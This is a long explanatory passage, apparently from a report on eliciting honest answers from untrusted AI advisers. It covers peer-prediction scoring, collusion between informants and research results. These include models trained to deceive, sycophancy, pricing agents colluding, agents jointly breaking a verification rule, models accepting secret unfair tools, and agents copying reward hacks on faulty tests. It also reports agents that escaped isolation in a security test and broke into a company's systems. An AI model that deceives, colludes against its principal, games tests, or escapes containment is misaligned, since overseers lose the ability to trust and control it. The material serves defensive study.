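### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all the informants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The algorithm does not need to know these beliefs. Each informant can report its private answer as it is or transform it by some rule, such as swapping A and B. The theorem states that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any informant a higher expected score.

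The proof uses *mutual information*, the average amount that one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, the source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which is 0.066 in the drug example. Transforming an answer can reduce its information about the target's answer but cannot increase it. Swapping every A and B loses no information, so two systems that always report the opposite of their views score as well as honest ones.

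Honesty here means that an informant reports its own view, so the score also rewards honest informants for matching on a mistake they share.

The second theorem allows the participants to have different beliefs, as long as the beliefs come from the same population and do not differ without limit. With enough informants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain more than a small amount ε by departing from it. The theorem gives a sufficient number of each:

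16(*I* + *L*)/ε × ln((*I* + *L*)/ε + *k*/δ)

Here *I* limits how strongly one answer can predict another, *L* limits how far beliefs can differ, *k* is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For four answers, with *I* and *L* both 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 informants and as many experts. Even then, ε is larger than the 0.066 that honest answers earned in the example. Most of the experiments used a few informants and one expert, so this theorem does little to explain their results.

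### Coordination on an outside cue

Neither theorem covers the trick with record numbers, because both assume that an informant reports only its own answer or some transformation of it. Two reports that depend on the same outside cue, such as a record number, can predict each other better than two honest opinions do. Once Birch follows the cue, an honest Alder would match Birch only half the time and lose points, so Alder does best to follow it too.

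Informants may settle on a cue without planning to. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting labels from a model with little or no reliable supervision. In one test, the labels were supposed to mark whether statements were factually correct, but with nearly every method they matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. These methods are not peer prediction, but the results show that the most prominent pattern in a model's answers may not be the one the principal wants.

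The desired pattern may also be missing altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model this rule. Its label-free method did no better than guessing.

If the hospital can identify the cue, it can remove the reward for following it. A forecaster who knew about the record numbers would already know what Birch would recommend, so Alder's answer would add nothing and score zero. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) applies this idea to workers who might secretly have a chatbot label data for them. The principal generates its own labels with a language model, which may differ from the one the workers use, and rewards workers only for agreement with each other that these labels do not explain. This works if the principal's labels capture most of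 what the workers' shortcuts have in common. It would not help against a cue the hospital had not thought of.

### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the answer keys only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They made 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

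This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four copies were honest, so favouring answers that resembled the majority might have produced part of the recovery. To rule out this explanation for their other results, Qiu and colleagues ran separate tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with models from different families. Peer prediction still distinguished the honest answers from the deceptive ones.

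### Weak forecasters and strong informants

In those tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers. They then measured how well each copy's score predicted whether it was honest. Models acting as judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the informants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

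Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the source. An expert that can solve the problem can already predict the target's answer fairly well, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert depends on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

The trend was not smooth. The next table shows the results when the informants were honest and deceptive copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

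| Expert | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80.3% |
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% |

The 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the deceptive copy, although smaller and larger experts from the same family did not. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one. That is sensible, but the hospital then needs a small answer key after all, and, as with any track record, the best expert on those questions may not be the best on others.

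Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. In another test, where the informants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger expert, wrong answers therefore tended to score higher than correct ones, whereas a model of the same size acting as a judge reached a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label keeps such correlations low, but this would not make them negative. Their explanation for the success of weak experts doesn't account for the negative correlation either, since an expert that needed no help should give uninformative scores, not misleading ones.

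The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A hospital should therefore test the method on the kind of question it plans to ask before relying on it.

### When most of the informants deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a single informant that departs from honesty, not a group that colludes. In a first test, they instructed one, two or three of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a lone deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up at least half the group.

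A weaker expert, SmolLM 360M, did better. Honest copies still scored higher when two of the four copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each copy's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. By this measure, honesty scored higher overall even when most of the others were deceptive.

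This is a limited test of collusion because the deceptive copies, though given the same instructions, did not communicate, agree on a particular lie or try to raise their scores. If three informants chose the same false answer and supported it with the same invented trial, each answer would make the others much easier to predict.

### The truth serum as a cure for sycophancy

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train models not to give in to users. Each training prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about the answer. The model answered each prompt 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would choose "true". The researchers treated the 64 responses as a group of informants.

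The user's opinion is a shared cue, but it is in the prompt for every response, so each prediction can account for it. If all 64 responses follow the user and predict that the others will too, they earn no reward. Until the predictions reflect this, however, answers that follow the user are more common than predicted and earn a reward. Sycophancy rose temporarily in four of the five training runs that used some version of this reward. When the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

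After training with the full reward, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on examples with known answers did slightly better, reducing changes to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes most sense where nobody has the answers. Only one of four other models showed a clear reduction on these questions, and the researchers had used the correct answers to decide which version of that model to keep.

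The theory does not explain these results well. Another version of the truth serum did not reduce sycophancy, even though it guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium in groups as small as three, while the original guarantees this only in large groups. Rewarding only the predictions did reduce sycophancy, although in theory this gives informants no incentive to choose one answer over another. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers is what matters, but they tested only four scoring methods on one set of questions.

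### Scoring reports and paying judges

Peer prediction can also score a written report against another report on the same case. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared such scores with other measures on seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Scores from a judge model agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting a text without adding information could raise them. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate.

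The most robust of these scores breaks the other report into claims and uses a model to estimate whether the report being scored supports each one. It then subtracts the support that the scored report gives to claims from an unrelated report. If Alder praised drug A in terms that would suit any patient, its report would support both sets of claims about equally and get a low score. If the model's estimates can be off by ε, a manipulation that adds no information can still raise the average score by up to 2ε.

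In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply peer prediction to several models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. They split the questions into two sets. For each pair of judges and each set, they count how often both said "correct" (*a*), how often both said "incorrect" (*d*), and how often they disagreed in each direction (*b* and *c*). They calculate *ad* − *bc* for each set and multiply the two results to get the reward. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods, and that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat some with 65 billion.

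The payment is zero for two judges that always say "correct", because *b*, *c* and *d* are then all zero. Chen and colleagues also state that honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do, but this cannot hold if the judges share an outside cue. Suppose each set has 50 questions, half of the answers are correct, and each honest judge is right 80% of the time. Typical counts would be 17 each for *a* and *d* and 8 each for *b* and *c*, so *ad* − *bc* is 225. Two judges that based their answers on the record numbers instead would have counts of 25, 0, 0 and 25, so *ad* − *bc* would be 625. Because the payment multiplies the results from the two sets, they would earn almost eight times as much as the honest pair.

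## When informants collude

Most of the methods so far work because no informant gains by being the only one to change its reports. Two informants might still gain by changing their reports together, as judges do under peer prediction when they follow a shared cue. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) proves that no payment scheme can make honesty strictly the best choice for informants who coordinate their reports after seeing the evidence. Payments can depend only on the reports, so the group can send whichever reports pay best, whatever its members saw.

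### A joint lie that suits both informants

In the earlier example of drug A, the best dose is 40 mg, and both Alder and the pharmacy chain's system favour a dose 8 mg higher. If the doctor prescribes the lower of the two reported doses, neither system gains by exaggerating alone. But if both report 48 mg, the patient gets the dose they favour. Each system's loss falls from 8², or 64, to zero, while the doctor's rises from zero to 64. Punishing mismatched reports would not prevent this, because the two reports match.

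Neither system needs to trust the other to keep to this arrangement. Once both report the state plus *b*, a lower report would make the dose lower than they favour, and a higher report would change nothing. As long as the doctor keeps the same rule, the joint lie is therefore an equilibrium, as honesty is, and both systems prefer the lie. If the pharmacy's system favoured only 3 mg more than the best dose, it would report 43 mg, and the patient would get 43 mg whatever Alder added.

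A doctor who suspects the arrangement cannot correct for it by subtracting 8 mg, for the same reason that this fails with a single biased informant. Two informants that share a bias and coordinate perfectly are in effect one, so the doctor can learn no more from their cheap talk than from Alder's alone.

*Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that, under fairly broad assumptions, a principal can get colluding experts to disclose everything if and only if the resulting outcome is *Pareto undominated* for them, meaning that no other outcome would suit some of them better and none of them worse. The honest dose of 40 mg fails this test because both systems prefer 48 mg.

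### Opposed informants and traded favours

Alder and Birch pass the test if they have opposite biases about a single dose. Birch favours 32 mg, so any dose above 40 mg is worse for Birch than 40 mg. Any dose below 40 mg is worse for Alder, so no joint lie helps both.

A payment can change this if one sponsor has more at stake. Suppose that missing its favoured dose costs Alder's sponsor three times as much as an equal miss costs Birch's. Raising the dose from 40 to 44 mg would reduce Alder's loss by 3 × (64 − 16) = 144 and increase Birch's by 144 − 64 = 80. If these losses are in dollars, Alder's sponsor could pay Birch's any amount between $80 and $144 and both would be better off. With equal stakes, no payment could make both better off.

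The sponsors can also trade favours instead of money. Imagine a heart patient who needs drug B and a kidney patient who needs drug A. The maker of A earns $300 from a heart prescription but only $100 from a kidney prescription, and the maker of B earns the reverse. If both systems report honestly, each maker earns $100. If both recommend A for the heart patient and B for the kidney patient, each maker earns $300. Both patients then get the wrong drug, and the doctor sees the two rival systems agree in each case.

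A similar trade can undermine the method of asking each informant about a different quantity. The doctor took the dose of A from Birch and the dose of B from Alder because neither had a stake in the question it answered. The best doses were 40 mg of A and 30 mg of B, but each system favoured 8 mg too much of its own sponsor's drug. If each overstated the dose of the other's drug by 4 mg, the patient would get 44 mg of A and 34 mg of B.

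| Reports | Alder's loss | Birch's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 64 | 64 |
| Both overstate by 4 mg | 32 | 32 |
| Only Birch overstates | 16 | 80 |
| Only Alder overstates | 80 | 16 |

Both systems do better by lying together than by both being honest. But each does best by reporting honestly while the other lies, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single case the agreement should collapse. Repetition can change this result. A system that breaks the agreement saves 16 now, but if its partner then returns to honesty, it loses 32 in every later case. The agreement can therefore last if there is always at least a one in three chance of another case and each system can see which doses the doctor prescribed.

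### Whether capable systems would coordinate by default

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they do not trust, by making collusion among those systems fail. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement, lists conditions that make collusion easier: the participants are few and similar, they communicate freely, they make repeated decisions that the others can observe, their plan works even if some of them drop out, and they all know that these conditions hold.

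A designer can reverse each condition, and Drexler thinks most of the reversals are good practice anyway. Different systems together propose better answers, and critics with opposing objectives catch more mistakes. A fixed model that handles each problem separately has no shared history on which to base a deal.

The dose examples support part of this. Without repetition or visible prescriptions, Alder and Birch cannot sustain their trade. But the joint lie by Alder and the pharmacy's system needs neither, because it suits both in every case. To prevent that lie, the doctor needs an informant with a different interest.

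Critics reply that systems far more capable than people would probably find a way to cooperate if they could all gain by it, even if their goals differed, and perhaps in a way their designers had not imagined. They might not need to exchange messages, since each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate if it expected them to do the same. People could not join such an arrangement, because they cannot predict the systems nearly as well.

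Drexler answers that general remarks about intelligent entities are not enough to dismiss a whole approach. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. That is a fair point, but a hospital choosing among products already on the market needs to know how likely its own arrangement is to fail. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer must treat copies of one model as a single source. Copies can support one another's deceptive answers even when they receive different questions.

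The two sides also disagree about whether collusion is harder in larger groups. Drexler expects it to be, since any member might expose it. One objection is that autocrats keep their inner circles small, which suggests that a larger group can be harder to control. The answer probably depends on how the principal uses the reports. A single honest system among twenty could expose the rest if the doctor would act on one objection that anyone can check, but eleven colluding systems are enough to mislead a doctor who follows the majority.

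### Matching choices without communicating

Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can match choices in this way. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and asked each model each question 90 times, with the answer options in three different orders.

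When told simply to pick an answer, the models in the main comparison gave matching answers more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than models in a mixed group.

More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list, although the list was in random order. This is slight evidence against the view that more capable systems will coordinate better, but the comparison covered only two models from one family. The games were harmless, so they test whether models can coordinate but not whether they would do so against a principal.

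Pricing experiments come closer to a conflict of interest. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents tended towards collusive prices, even when prompted not to collude. The paper argues that this is not just an artefact of a small, artificial market, because real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. Pricing agents also see one another's choices in every round, which Drexler advises designers to avoid.

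### Approving work without the evidence

In other experiments, agents check one another's work. In a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang, two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the messages can carry only about a thousand, so an agent that follows this rule must always reject. Across ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in about 94% of the ten-episode runs.

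*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) traces this behaviour to accurate feedback. An agent earns ten points if its verdict matches whether its partner's work was actually correct. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it without evidence earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The model studied did about 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected work presented without evidence was therefore marked wrong after most episodes.

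Agents usually relaxed the rule in their private notes before they broke it. In the original runs, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 and all 100 based on Claude Opus 4.6 did so. Some pairs also explicitly agreed to accept.

The agents colluded by breaking the principal's rule together, but they did not generally pass on falsehoods, because the work they approved was usually correct. No agent could both follow the rule and approve good work. The principal still lost its check on the work. If two agents approve everything, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that the work is correct stays at 87%.

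### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version of this game to find out what keeps collusion going once it starts. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted without the log for the second time, then resumed it repeatedly, changing one thing each time. The study used 15 histories from each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log in the next four or five episodes.

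| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
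| Both agents replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The reward was necessary to start collusion, since pairs that never had one never colluded, but it was not necessary to sustain it. With the penalty, accepting without the log could never earn more than rejecting, but the penalty had no clear effect unless a message explained the violation, and even then only GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour much.

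When there was no reward, replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding because the new agent always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

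After the reward stopped, memory sustained the collusion, but the part of memory responsible differed between models. Deleting the agents' past messages at that stage ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek.

Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. They also come from one game, in which accepting a summary was a reasonable response to an impossible rule. The agents that kept colluding after the reward stopped are harder to excuse.

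### Secret advantages

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept a tool for colluding when they were free to refuse. In two four-player games, one about bluffing and one about a shared resource, they offered a model either a private channel to one other player or secret strategy hints for the two of them. They told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

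Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the openly unfair offers. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. A model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same offer in milder words.

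A partner's refusal could still prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but 97% of the time it chose Claude as its partner. Claude always declined, so only 3% of these offers led to a working alliance. This supports Drexler's point about diversity.

When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the channel. The behaviour of the eight open-weight models did not change. Bluffing is part of one of these games, and seeking an advantage over other players differs from deceiving someone who relies on the model for advice.

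### How cheating spreads

Informants can also misbehave together because one copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code that targeted the test, which its instructions forbade. Its other options were to submit correct code and fail, or to report the fault.

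Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Two explanations fit these results: agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the cheat also shows them a method that works. Changing only the label helps separate these explanations. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

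Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not last, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

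None of this required an agreement or a shared interest. A slanted answer could spread in the same way among systems that read one another's work, and would then look to the doctor like independent agreement.

Few experiments test the doctor's own problem, in which several advisers mislead someone who depends on them. *Lying with Truths* (2026) comes close, with simulations in which colluding agents often led models from 14 families to false beliefs by using true fragments of information about real rumours. Because the researchers set up the attack, the results show that such collusion can work but don't show that advisers would choose it.

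### Keeping informants apart

If informants cannot communicate, they cannot negotiate a trade or copy a slanted answer. Valsecchi describes a model in which a decision maker lets experts talk only within separate groups and so learns more than they would like to reveal. In Vaid's large teams, agents with an empty record almost never cheated (2 of 314). A doctor who only needs to put the same question to three systems can also easily keep them separate.

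Keeping informants apart also prevents honest ones from warning one another. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents in Vaid's experiment cheated too. One honest warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. A hospital that lets its systems exchange criticisms should therefore check answers before sharing them. It would also do better to remove a bad answer than to leave it visible and labelled as rejected by a reviewer.

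Separation can fail in practice. According to Luo and colleagues, OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that escaped from its security test in July 2026, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separation also does not prevent a joint lie that each informant can work out for itself, such as adding the same *b*.

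### Clearing memory and mixing models

Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in all of Cahyono's histories, but a partial wipe was much less reliable. If the reward continues, a full wipe only restarts the process, and DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within four episodes. Vaid also found that a fresh start helped. New agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents that had seen no cheat.

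Luo and colleagues object that memory makes agents useful over long projects. The objection is weaker for the doctor, who can start a new session for each patient and paste in the relevant records. This would make it harder for Alder and Birch to trade one patient's treatment for another's, unless their sponsors had built the trade into the models.

Using models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a newcomer from another developer and left the reward unchanged, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The choice of models mattered more than whether they came from different developers. New pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini began to collude in only 3 of 30 runs, while pairs that included DeepSeek did so far more often. A hospital should therefore look for at least one system that has resisted collusion in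 tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 resisted copying in Vaid's tests. It should also vary the wording of its tests, because changes in wording easily changed the answers that Zeng and Rudzicz received.

### Paying informants to expose a partner

A hospital could also offer a reward to the first informant that proves a joint lie. The reward has to exceed what the informant would gain by staying silent. If the lie earns each sponsor $100 per patient and each expects 50 more patients, the reward must exceed $5,000 plus any penalty the exposing sponsor would face. Each sponsor then has to worry that the other will claim the reward first, which may prevent the collusion.

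The hospital must be able to check the proof, or Birch could earn the reward by accusing an honest Alder. The hospital may be able to check it if the two systems exchanged messages, but not if they reached the same lie separately.

Cahyono, Luo and colleagues, Vaid, and Zeng and Rudzicz did not test such a reward, but Cahyono cites related results that are somewhat encouraging. In one study, agents colluded less when they paid a deposit that they would lose if caught. In another, a single participant could break up collusion among pricing algorithms by playing a no-regret strategy, which over time does at least as well as any fixed choice would have. In a third, a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it.

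### Repairing the cause

The most effective remedy in Cahyono's experiment was to make the rule possible to follow, which worked without a monitor first having to catch the colluding agents. Cahyono removed the limit on message length, told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and made one agent's work faulty. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, almost as rarely as agents with no memory of colluding.

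Vaid's faulty test is a similar cause. Adding a note that the test was faulty helped there too, reducing copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had also faced impossible tasks, and an investigation by the evaluator METR found that they were trying to make the scorer pass them.

A hospital can avoid creating such pressures. If it marks down any system that admits uncertainty, or requires a citation where no trial exists, it may teach all of its informants the same bad habit. But it cannot remove the sponsors' interest in selling drugs. Moving Alder to a subscription would end the payment, but any slant already in the model's weights would remain until someone retrained it.

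### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to train the behaviour out of the model instead. An obvious approach is to punish an agent for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses a further λ. Without the log, rejecting is the better choice only if

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

The extra penalty has to be harsher when the agents are better at their tasks. It must exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, and 196 points when 99% is correct.

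PROVE avoids this by rewarding the use of evidence. An agent that has received the full log gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it loses 1 point for accepting and gets 0 for rejecting, whether or not the work was good. PROVE credits the agent separately for solving its own task, so that training on the verdicts does not make it worse at that task.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 interactions of six episodes each. In ten-episode runs on new sequences of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. When the channel could carry the full log, the share of verdicts that accepted work on the basis of that log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the model had not simply learned to reject. A trained agent also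 resisted an untrained partner that accepted everything, but it did not change the partner's behaviour.

These tests used the same kind of game as the training, with some changes to the rule's wording and the message limit. Monitoring a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that existing detectors mostly detect whether an agent was instructed to collude, not whether it decided to.

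PROVE also needs an automatic way to confirm that the evidence arrived. A hospital could similarly check that a reviewing system had opened the full trial report before endorsing Alder's recommendation. The hospital could train its own reviewer to insist on seeing the report first, but only the drug makers can retrain Alder and Birch, and they may prefer not to.
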